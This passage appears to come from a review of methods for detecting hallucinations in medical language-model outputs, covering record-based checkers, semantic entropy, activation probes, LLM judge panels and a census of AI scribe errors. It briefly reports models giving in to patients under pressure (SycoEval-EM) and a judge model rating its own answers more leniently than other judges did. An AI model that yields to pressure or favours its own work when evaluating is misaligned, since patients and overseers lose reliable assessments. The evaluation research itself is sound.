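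A medical answer can also fail in ways that a search for one supporting passage won't reveal, such as faulty reasoning from true facts. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) divide the checking among seven agents, which are language models with separate tasks, including checking medical facts, citations, logic, context and safety. The checker is part of a red-teaming framework, a set of programs that look for a model's weaknesses. In the framework's other tests, an attacking program keeps changing its questions until the model fails. For hallucinations, the researchers instead used a fixed, curated set of 260 items and had the agents judge the answers of 15 models.

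On average, more than 74% of the answers contained a hallucination or factual error. Pan and colleagues chose items to expose failures, included older models such as o3 and Llama 4 Scout, and counted seven categories of error, including contraindicated treatments. The 74% is therefore not comparable to the 13.3% that gastroenterologists found in chatbots' answers about pancreatitis, and it is not an estimate of how often patients get wrong answers.

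Dividing the work among agents lets a reviewer see which kind of error each one found, but it can increase false alarms. Suppose each of seven agents wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, independently of the others. If one flag is enough to fail an answer, about 30% of sound answers will fail. A team that copies this design should measure the false-alarm rate of the combined verdict as well as each agent's own.

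### What "not found" can mean

A checker can fail to find support for a claim because the model invented it. But the claim may also be true but unrecorded, recorded in a note the checker can't open, or present in the record but missed by the search.

The VeriFact data contain many true statements of this kind. MIMIC-III includes intensive care notes and some test reports but lacks notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department and outpatient clinics. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had those notes and had also talked to the patients. The same problem arises in practice when a patient is new to a hospital, since the checker will label most of a correct history "Not Addressed". If clinicians add details from memory to a model's draft, the checker will flag those too.

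The search had the largest effect on VeriFact's results. With five retrieved facts per claim, its agreement with clinicians on model-written claims was 70.9%. Agreement rose to 77.3% with ten facts, 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50, and was still rising when the team reached its hardware limits. When the search covered only the current admission, agreement with 50 facts fell to 83.6%. If a narrow search returns "not found", the system should therefore search more widely before showing that result to a clinician.

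Some teams may be able to skip the search. The median patient in this data had 25 notes of about 375 words each, or about 9,400 words in total, which fits in a single prompt to a current model. But complete hospital records are much longer, and Fox and colleagues cite *Is GraphRAG needed?* (2026) as evidence that models extract facts less reliably from deep inside long prompts.

Checking a claim that something did not happen requires a different kind of search, because a list of similar entries cannot establish, for example, that a patient received no blood thinners in the past 12 hours. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn each claim into a database query. It combines the patient's tables with general drug knowledge, such as the fact that nitroprusside is a vasodilator (a drug that widens blood vessels). If the blood thinner query returns nothing,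 the table contains no such dose, but this supports the claim only if staff record every dose there.

Checkers also define "not found" differently, and some have no such verdict. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) labels each statement only "Supported" or "Not Supported", so a statement missing from the record gets the same label as one the record contradicts. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset of medical claims, separates insufficient evidence from irrelevant evidence. That distinction is worth copying because irrelevant evidence suggests that the search failed.

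The definition also matters for training. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) compares two datasets that use the label "not enough information". In its examples, one dataset gives the label to a claim with no evidence attached, and the other gives it to the claim that vitamin C prevents colds, which studies have not settled. A model can learn the first usage by detecting an empty evidence field, but that doesn't help with the second. The study gives this difference as one reason models trained on one dataset did not transfer equally well to the other.

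A "not found" result is stronger evidence of a hallucination when the reference is more complete. A visit transcript should contain everything that was said, so if an AI scribe's note reports something missing from the transcript, that is strong evidence of a hallucination unless part of the recording was inaudible. For a discharge summary, where the patient record may be incomplete, "not found" is a reason to ask where the statement came from. A "supported" statement can still be wrong, because the summary may repeat a mistake in the record.

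## Detecting errors from a model's uncertainty

A checker that compares a claim with the patient's record can't confirm or refute the claim if the record doesn't address it. Uncertainty-based detectors work without a reference. They rely on the assumption that a model without the right information will give different answers when asked the same question several times.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which is wrong. The paper calls such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that controls the model's random choice of words.

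### Entropy and consistency

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one. Token entropy measures the spread of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and natural logarithms give a result in nats. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens have half each. Token entropy takes little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities. But it also rises when the model is uncertain only about the wording, for example between "5 mg" and "five milligrams".

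To check sampling consistency, software prompts the model with the same question several times and measures how far the whole answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, a well-known version that *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes, scores each sentence by its consistency with the other samples. It needs only the text of the answers, but it can't show which words in a sentence are wrong.

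Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to meanings, an idea that members of Farquhar's team first proposed in 2023. The software samples about ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. It then calculates

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c. The standard version estimates P(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A discrete version uses each group's share of the samples, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

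Suppose a model answers a question about a drug's dose ten times:

| Answer | Number of answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 10 mg | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 mg | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. Ten different doses would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers give zero even if the dose is wrong, so this method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

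The 0.80 applies to the question as a whole, so the answers "2.5 mg" and "5 mg" would get the same score, although nine of the ten samples disagree with the first and only three with the second. A detector that assesses a particular answer should therefore also report how many samples disagree with it.

Errors in grouping answers also distort the uncertainty score. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, which overstated the uncertainty because the answers agreed. The software could separate "5 mg" from "5 mg once daily" in the same way.

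Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old. They answered from memory because they made too few errors to study when given the source passages. An AI scribe works from a transcript, so these results are more relevant to chatbots.

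### Applying the method to a long text

A clinical note contains many claims, and two drafts may differ only because they cover different details. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and they averaged the entropy over the questions for each claim.

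For a note, the claim "takes lisinopril 10 mg" would become the question "What dose of lisinopril does the patient take?", and the scribe's model would answer it from the transcript. A note with 90 claims would need 540 extra answers, with two questions per claim and three answers per question. If the speech recognition software had turned "15" into "50" in the transcript, all the new answers could repeat the mistake.

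### Classifiers trained on activations

While a model processes text, its layers produce large sets of numbers called activations. Developers can record these, label the model's answers as right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on three medical models and one general model, all of them open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from medical exams and research abstracts. The probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. Its AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across the models. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers tried every layer and reported the best one.

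Probes using 500 randomly chosen neurons did almost as well, so the signal is spread across much of the layer. Changing the activations did not reliably correct the answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that such changes corrected none of the hallucinations in seven models. A system can therefore use a probe to decide when to withhold an answer or send it for review, but the probe doesn't provide a way to correct the answer.

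A probe that runs before the model answers also gives every possible answer to a question the same score. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, instead used activations from all layers at the end of the answer, so different answers can get different scores. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions, their probe beat an entropy score for Vicuna 7B, with an AUC of 0.887 to 0.804, but trailed slightly for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.690 to 0.697. *Detection Without Correction* found that simple confidence scores beat probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters, though the probes had the advantage of being able to raise a flag before the model answered.

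The methods need different levels of access to the model:

| Method | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency, discrete semantic entropy | Text of repeated answers | Several new answers per question |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Standard semantic entropy | Token probabilities and repeated answers | Several new answers per question |
| Probe | Internal activations | Labelled examples and training, then little |

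A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can use all of these methods. A clinic that buys an AI scribe usually receives only the finished note, so the vendor would have to run the detector. An outsider can also run the text through a second, open model and train a probe on that model's activations, as *External Observers May See More Clearly* does. A probe trained on one model's activations can't simply be moved to another model, so a vendor that changes its model has to train a new probe.

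### Combining signals, and the trouble with test sets

Entropy and probes can catch different errors. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested systems that decline to answer when a risk score is too high (*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, 2026). Many of Qwen3 4B's wrong answers to trivia questions had almost zero semantic entropy, but a probe often gave them a higher risk score.

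With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, a system using entropy alone had to decline nearly every question to bring the error rate among those it answered down to 15%. Adding the probe made lower error rates possible. On a harder set of medical questions, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its target error rate. All four models in the study were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

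*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several uncertainty scores while limiting false alarms. For each score, the method calculates roughly what share of known correct cases scored at least as high as the new case. With four scores and a 10% limit on false alarms, it flags the new case if one share is at most about 1.2%, two are at most 2.4%, three are at most 3.6%, or all four are at most 4.8%. The method does not limit missed errors, and its limit on false alarms holds only if new questions resemble the known ones.

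Published results for all these methods depend heavily on the test set. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors and found that four of six popular test sets include the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these sets, a simple comparison of the words in the answers reached an AUC of 0.98 without using the model. On MedHallu, a medical set, it reached 0.71. A detector can therefore score well on such sets by detecting differences in phrasing.

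The other two sets use text that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, the best probes still reached about 0.91. On RAGTruth, where models write from supplied passages and people label the errors, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. Of the six sets, RAGTruth most resembles an AI scribe's work, although it contains news and general questions instead of consultations. For scribes, comparing the text with the transcript is therefore the better-supported method.

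### How CHECK combines a database with uncertainty

In *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) describe CHECK, which they developed at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida and UCSF. They tested it mainly on questions about clinical trials, such as who could take part and what side effects occurred.

The database consists of summaries that a Llama model wrote from records on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. An LLM judge decides separately whether the database supports a statement and whether it contradicts it. The two decisions lead to four possible verdicts:

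| Supported? | Contradicted? | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact | 1 |
| No | Yes | Hallucination | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Judgment error | 0.5 |
| No | No | Coverage gap | 0.5 |

In parallel, a classifier assesses the answer without the database. Five open models (four from the Llama family or based on it, and one from DeepSeek) process the finished answer token by token. At each position, the software records the probabilities each model assigns to the possible tokens. From these it calculates entropy, other measures of uncertainty, and the differences between the models. It summarises these measures over the whole answer, and a combination of three standard machine-learning methods turns the summary into a probability of hallucination. CHECK doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer.

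Differences between models' predictions can expose errors that entropy misses. CHECK measures these differences with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P and Q are two models' probabilities for the same token. Suppose one model gives 90% to "5" and 10% to "10" as the next token in a dose, and another gives the reverse. Each model looks confident, with an entropy of only 0.33, but the divergence between them is 1.76. If both models had learned the same wrong dose, the divergence would be close to zero.

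CHECK then compares the database verdict with the classifier's:

| Database | Classifier | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | Accept the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Flag it, and possibly have the model rewrite it |
| Hallucination | Fact | Send to an expert, since the models may have learned a falsehood in training |
| Fact | Hallucination | Send to an expert, since the reasoning may be faulty |
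| Coverage gap | Either | Use the classifier's verdict until an expert confirms it |

The experts' decisions go back into the database and the classifier's training data. The published rule specifies no action for judgment errors, which were rare.

The number of coverage gaps largely determines the experts' workload. When the answering model had only a trial's title, 29% of its answers were coverage gaps, or about 435 of 1,500. Reviewers checked the classifier on 20 of these gaps, the ten with the highest probabilities of hallucination and the ten with the lowest, and agreed with it on 19. This is little evidence of how well the classifier handles the uncertain cases in between.

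### The fall from 31% to 0.3%

The abstract says that CHECK reduced the hallucination rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 31% to 0.3%. The figures come from an experiment in which the model answered 15 questions about each of 100 trials, with three kinds of context:

| Context given to the model | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
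| Full register record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Prepared summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

Only the context changed between the rows, so the fall measures the benefit of giving the model the information it needs, not the effect of the classifier. The full register record alone accounts for 27.4 of the 30.7 percentage points. This is useful evidence for supplying good sources, but not evidence that CHECK detects or removes hallucinations.

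The judge also used the prepared summaries as its reference, so in the last row the model was given the same text its answers were checked against. The 0.3% therefore measures how often its answers contradicted the summaries, not how often they were wrong about the trials. A language model wrote the summaries and people reviewed only a subset, though the paper calls them human-curated.

For example, one sample summary covers a trial of an experimental treatment in 11 children with brain tumours, with no comparison group. The model's conclusion is that the trial "can be considered successful in demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of the treatment, which a trial this small can't establish. If the database contains that sentence, an answer that repeats it will count as a fact.

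Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues also compare the 0.3% with error rates of 5–10% in giving drugs to patients, and conclude that CHECK beats accepted safety thresholds. Answering questions from a supplied summary is much easier than giving drugs to patients, so the comparison doesn't show that the system is safe for clinical use.

### The classifier's AUC of 0.95 to 0.96

The classifier is a better test of CHECK's detection, but its training data weaken the result. The team trained it on answers from the summary condition, which were mostly factual, and from the title condition, which included nearly all the hallucinations. Even correct answers are likely to differ in detail and phrasing depending on whether the model had a full summary or a title, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise which one the model had.

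This effect could be large. If the team used every factual and hallucinated answer from the two conditions, about 72% of the factual answers and 1% of the hallucinated ones came from summaries. A program that recognised only the condition would then have an AUC of about 0.85. The classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on the trial answers, so it probably learned something more, but we can't tell how much from this test. The title condition alone produced about 570 factual and 465 hallucinated answers, enough for a fairer test in which every answer has the same type of context.

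The labels came from the LLM judge, the same Llama model that had written the answers. The AUC therefore measures how well the classifier predicts the judge's verdicts. If the judge accepted a false answer, the classifier was scored as correct for accepting it too. The team also left out coverage gaps and judgment errors, which removed many of the hardest cases. Three scientists checked some of the judge's verdicts, but people did not label the full test set.

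The other tests avoid some of these problems but use artificial errors:

| Test material | Origin of the false text | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about trials | Llama's own errors, according to the judge | 0.95 | 66% | 79% |
| Descriptions of diseases | GPT-4o falsified correct paragraphs on request | 0.96 | 97% | 79% |
| Medical licensing questions | Wrong multiple-choice options | 0.95 | 94% | 93% |

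Only the trial answers contain errors that a model made without being told to, and the classifier missed about 28 of the 82 hallucinations in them. The high AUC doesn't show this because, unlike sensitivity, it doesn't depend on where the team sets the threshold. The classifier also did worse on single claims (AUC of 0.90 for trials and 0.76 for diseases) than on paragraphs. That is a drawback for clinical notes, where single claims need to be flagged.

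Deliberate falsehoods may also be easier to detect than natural errors. In another test, GPT-4o falsified answers from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. GPT-4o distinguished the true versions from the false ones with 96.2% accuracy by taking the majority of five yes-or-no answers. CHECK's classifier reached 98.4%, only 2.2 percentage points higher than this much simpler method.

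CHECK did help identify which exam answers needed more work. GPT-4o's accuracy was above 96% on the 30% of questions with the lowest hallucination probabilities, but 70–87% in the groups that made up the highest 40%. The team had GPT-4o answer the questions in the highest 40% again, 12 times each, and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy across all 1,273 questions from 90.9% to 92.1%, or by about 15 questions. The abstract credits CHECK with a gain of 5 percentage points, but most of that gain came earlier, from having GPT-4o reason step by step.

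### Kapadia and Masum's risk score

In *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs*, Kapadia and Masum (2026) also use uncertainty to decide which answers need more work. Their software calculates five uncertainty signals from a medical model's answer to a question, and a decision layer uses these signals to choose which answers to escalate. A guidance layer then directs a GPT model to add clinical knowledge to the escalated answers before they reach the patient. Physicians can adjust the thresholds to escalate more or fewer answers.

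The researchers tested the system on three sets of biomedical questions and report that safety increased by up to 38% at the most sensitive setting. They also report that no setting made the results worse, because a safeguard can restore the original answer. In live use, such a safeguard has to choose between the original and the revised answer without an answer key.

Entropy differed more than any other signal between escalated and other answers. But the system used uncertainty to choose which answers to escalate, so this finding partly reflects that selection rule. Comparing right and wrong answers would better show which signals predict errors.

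Despite its name, the "hallucination risk score" estimates only how likely an answer is to be wrong. None of its inputs measures how much harm the error could do. A team would have to check the score's calibration before reading it as a probability.

*Beyond Accuracy* scores dangerous wording but doesn't estimate whether the answer is wrong. *CareGuardAI* produces a hallucination score and uses a second model to rate clinical safety on five levels adapted from ISO 14971, from minimal risk to life-threatening. The safety rating applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show how serious a particular hallucination would be.

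For each claim, a risk-graded classifier can use the model's uncertainty to estimate the likelihood of an error and grade the error's severity separately. Suppose a chatbot's answer has a 60% chance of being wrong about whether to take a tablet with food, where either choice is harmless, and a 5% chance of being wrong about a weekly methotrexate dose. Ranking by uncertainty alone would put the food advice first, but a clinician should check the methotrexate dose first because an error there could kill the patient.

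## Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge needs only the finished note and a reference, unlike most uncertainty scores. VeriFact and CuraView include a judge that reads a few retrieved facts for each statement. A judge can also read the whole note and transcript, which Fox and colleagues describe as the standard check on AI scribes.

### What the judge reads and answers

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) includes a typical prompt, in which the judge, OpenAI's o3, has to act as an experienced medical professional. The judge receives the task, the patient text, the correct answer and the outputs of several models. It scores hallucination, omission and incompleteness as 0 or 1 each, with a short justification that cites evidence. There is no correct answer for a new clinical note, so the judge has to rely on the transcript or the record.

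Some judges give scores instead. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests AI-written reports of rare diseases, the judge scores factuality and omissions out of ten but marks hallucination only as pass or fail. Any invented content fails the report, so the result doesn't distinguish a wrong date from an invented tumour.

The prompt also needs a rule for doubtful cases. The lenient judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization* may call a claim hallucinated only after looking for a direct mention, a synonym and a reasonable inference. Doubtful claims therefore tend to pass. The same model would flag many of them if the rule were reversed.

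Model judges can find errors that people overlook. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), adjudicators reviewed 834 sections of text that might contain a factual error. GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of them, whereas all the human annotators had flagged a hallucination that GPT-5 missed in only eight. The adjudicators found an error in most of the 834, but that doesn't show how many of GPT-5's 389 were right. Other judges do much worse, such as a GPT-4o-mini judge that reached 54.6% accuracy on mental health answers. Judges can also invent problems, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field.

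### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can reduce mistakes if its members make different ones. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of false accusations. A majority vote accepts 2.8% if their mistakes are independent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), but 10% if they all make the same mistakes. Models from one family are likely to share mistakes, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that a GPT judge may give high scores to GPT-written text because neither model detects the error.

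Voting can also fail to reveal a weakness that all the judges share. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three judges voted on 95 simulated emergency consultations. They agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether the model gave in to the patient (kappa 0.957 and 0.936). But one physician labelled five conversations "avoidance" and the other labelled ten, while the panel never used that label.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested what happens when a model judges its own answers. The study cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations, and four models answered what was left. The same four models then judged whether each answer handled the missing information properly or was too confident. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers too confident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them too confident on average. Using the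 other judges' ratings moved GPT-5.5 from second place to third. Part of the gap was because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. Adjusting for that left a gap of about 10 percentage points, which could still be due to chance when GPT-5.5 is considered alone.

Adding judges didn't reliably bring the verdicts closer to those of clinicians. On 50 of the answers, Afrasyab compared several voting rules with the stricter of two independent clinicians:

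| Rule for approving an answer | Kappa with the stricter clinician |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 |
| At least two of four judges | 0.30 |
| At least three of four judges | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 |
| All four judges | 0.56 |

The intervals overlap widely, so the order could change in a larger sample. Even when all four judges approved an answer, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of them. Other evidence favours using a panel of judges. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models matched expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases, while the jury rescored 300.

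### The census of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues used a panel with a tiebreak in their scribe census of August 2026, where they found the invented aspirin allergy. They carried out the census at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools and stands to gain if buyers decide that scribes need checking. They tested none of Composo's products. They published their prompts and every verdict, but not the notes, because the scribes' terms of service restrict publishing them.

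The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial products. Of these, 57 were recorded UK primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes in all. The review had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
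2. The same model rated their importance, and the 5,898 rated high or medium went to the panel.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with orders to refute the candidate if they could defend doing so. Both upheld 423 candidates and both rejected 4,663.
4. GPT-5.4 settled the other 812 and upheld 195 of them, for a total of 618.

This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but the third model has to review only 812 candidates instead of 5,898.

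Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one upheld error. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%. The rate was 17% for the team's own scenarios and 37% for consultations from public collections, so the team's scenarios didn't inflate the result. Rates for the three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but this isn't a fair ranking because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts, while the other two received audio.

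The true number of errors is probably higher. The searches may have missed some, nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 rated unimportant, and judges are poor at spotting omissions.

The five largest groups contain more than half of the 618 findings. The table also estimates how many distinct errors they represent.

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
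| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | Paracetamol at half the dose the clinician gave |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient called John Smith becomes "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, and the note has only the advice that follows from it |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" becomes a date in August 2026 |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | 13 | A telephone consultation with examination findings |

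The first group includes the aspirin allergy that the software invented when the patient's answer was inaudible. The panel gave this error its highest importance rating, and it was critical under the severity rubric. The group also includes an error in one note where Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

Under the rubric, 476 of the 617 graded findings were critical. The importance filter and the panel had already removed most of the minor errors, so this proportion doesn't apply to all scribe errors.

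The mix of errors also reflects which ones a judge can easily check. The panel upheld 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those about fabricated content. It upheld only 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite, such as an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) that the note lists as performed when the practice had not yet booked it. The judge can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but to check a plan it has to decide how firm the clinician's words were. In such cases, a model told to refute candidate errors will usually find a way to defend the note's wording.

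### Changing only the instruction

To measure how much the instruction mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same.

Under the strict instruction, which was used in the census, the model had to be "a hard skeptic" and reject anything it could defend as paraphrase, normal documentation practice, justified inference or clinically immaterial. It also had to reject whenever it was uncertain. Under the lenient instruction, it had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

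| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld (of 1,295) | Share upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction multiplied the count by 8.5. It kept all 134 candidates that the panel had upheld and added 889 more. The most striking change was for text under the wrong heading, where the share upheld rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. Most reviewers would want such text moved, even though it is easy to defend as harmless.

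The experiment doesn't show which rate is right. The strict instruction discards real errors that seem minor, and the lenient one keeps errors that many clinicians would not correct. The experiment does isolate the effect of the instruction better than *Beyond Literal Summarization*, where the lenient judge could also consult medical terminologies.

The choice of model affected the share of notes reported to contain errors, though less than the instruction did. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. A team using only GPT-5.5 would have reported errors in more than half of the notes instead of about three in ten.

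The full panel upheld only one percentage point more than Claude Opus 5 alone, a difference that could be chance. The difference was small because GPT-5.4 usually sided with Claude Opus 5 when it broke ties. In about 680 of the 812 ties in the whole census, GPT-5.5 voted to uphold the candidate and Claude Opus 5 didn't, and GPT-5.4 rejected roughly three quarters of these. A different voting rule would have changed the result more. The panel upheld 10.5% of the census's 5,898 candidates, but it would have upheld 7.2% if GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 had to agree, and 20.9% if one vote were enough.

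### Comparing published rates

Two studies can report nearly the same rate but measure different things. One vendor's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, found hallucinations in 31% of its AI-written notes, almost exactly the census figure, but its reviewers answered only one yes-or-no question about each note. They also found hallucinations in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. The census included no notes by clinicians, so it can't show whether the scribes make more errors than doctors do.

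Measured error rates can also differ for the same notes, depending on who or what reviews them. *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes* (Bergman et al., 2026) compared AI-written and clinician-written notes for 385 consultations in five countries. Bergman and colleagues all have ties to the vendor whose product they tested. According to Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. The vendor published both figures, but a buyer who saw only the lower one would think errors were about a quarter as common as the automated reviewer found.

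NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but there is no official standard for measuring it. A buyer should therefore ask for the judge's full instruction, the model used, the voting rule, the kinds of error checked for and whether the rate is per note, sentence or claim. If two suppliers' answers differ, their rates can't be compared.

Running one judge over both products, using the same consultations, is safer, but the result may still depend on the instruction. In the census, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one. Two of the three products also swapped places in the ranking. A buyer can have more confidence in a product that does better under both instructions.

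The census method costs about $530 in model fees for 565 notes, which is cheap enough to repeat. But it sends complete notes and transcripts to two AI companies, so a hospital would need data agreements before using it on real patients' records.

### What the clinicians' checks can show

Two clinicians checked samples of the census findings. One was a physician on the author team, and the other had no part in the study. For each finding, they saw the full note and transcript but not whether the panel had upheld or rejected it.

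| Clinician | Upheld findings judged genuine | Rejected candidates judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The first column suggests that nearly all of the panel's findings are real, with intervals of 77% to 99% and 76% to 100%. But the second column shows that the clinicians also accepted every candidate the panel had rejected, which makes the first column harder to interpret.

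Two explanations fit this result. The rejected candidates may have been real errors too. The team drew them from 1,697 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, often for following normal documentation practice. If all 1,697 were real errors, the number of findings would rise from 618 to about 2,300. Alternatively, clinicians may tend to agree when shown a supposed error with supporting quotations.

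A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of flags that are genuine, and *f* the share of false flags that a clinician accepts. If the clinician accepts every genuine flag, the share accepted overall is

a = p + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the clinician accepts 95% of all flags, including every correct one. If the clinician never accepts a false flag, 95% of the flags are correct. If the clinician accepts 90% of false flags, only 50% are correct. The checks didn't measure how often the clinician accepts false flags, because the team included no flags that it knew to be false.

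The physician author didn't agree with everything in a separate session, when asked whether ten omissions that the panel had rejected should have counted as errors. The physician answered for eight of them and said no each time. Most of those items showed only part of the note, so the two sessions aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a clinician's verdict, like a model's, can depend on how the question is asked.

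In *MedCaseAgent*, the judge and the clinicians agreed on hallucination in all 30 comparisons because they passed every report, so their agreement doesn't show whether the judge would detect a hallucination. Kappa is undefined in this case, since two raters who always say "pass" would agree every time by chance.

A team can measure *f* by adding flags it knows to be false, such as one that disputes a correctly recorded dose. If a clinician accepts two of 20 false flags and 95% of the detector's own flags, *p* is about 94%. The independent clinician in the census spent 44 minutes on 16 items, so 20 added flags would take about an hour.

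## Errors that automatic detectors miss

Detectors that check each statement in a note against a transcript or record miss omissions, because an omission leaves no statement to check. They can also miss a false statement if the transcript or record contains the same mistake. Detectors based on a model's uncertainty can miss a false statement that the model repeats with confidence.

### Omissions

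Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), which analyses user feedback, reports complaints from clinicians about notes that leave out symptoms, treatment discussions and plans.

To test whether LLM judges catch omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes that were known to be missing a specific fact. They had language models list the facts in each transcript, corrected a reference note to match the list, and then deleted one fact from a copy. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed a check by other models. The main test set has 293 notes with one omission, 202 with one added or altered detail, and 112 clean notes.

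The team built eight judges by varying three settings. Each judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note or also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times. The team then measured how often each judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered details but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

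A clinic has no clean version of a note to compare with, and the judges could barely tell notes with an omission from clean ones when they assessed each note alone. The two yes-or-no judges that also checked for missing facts flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

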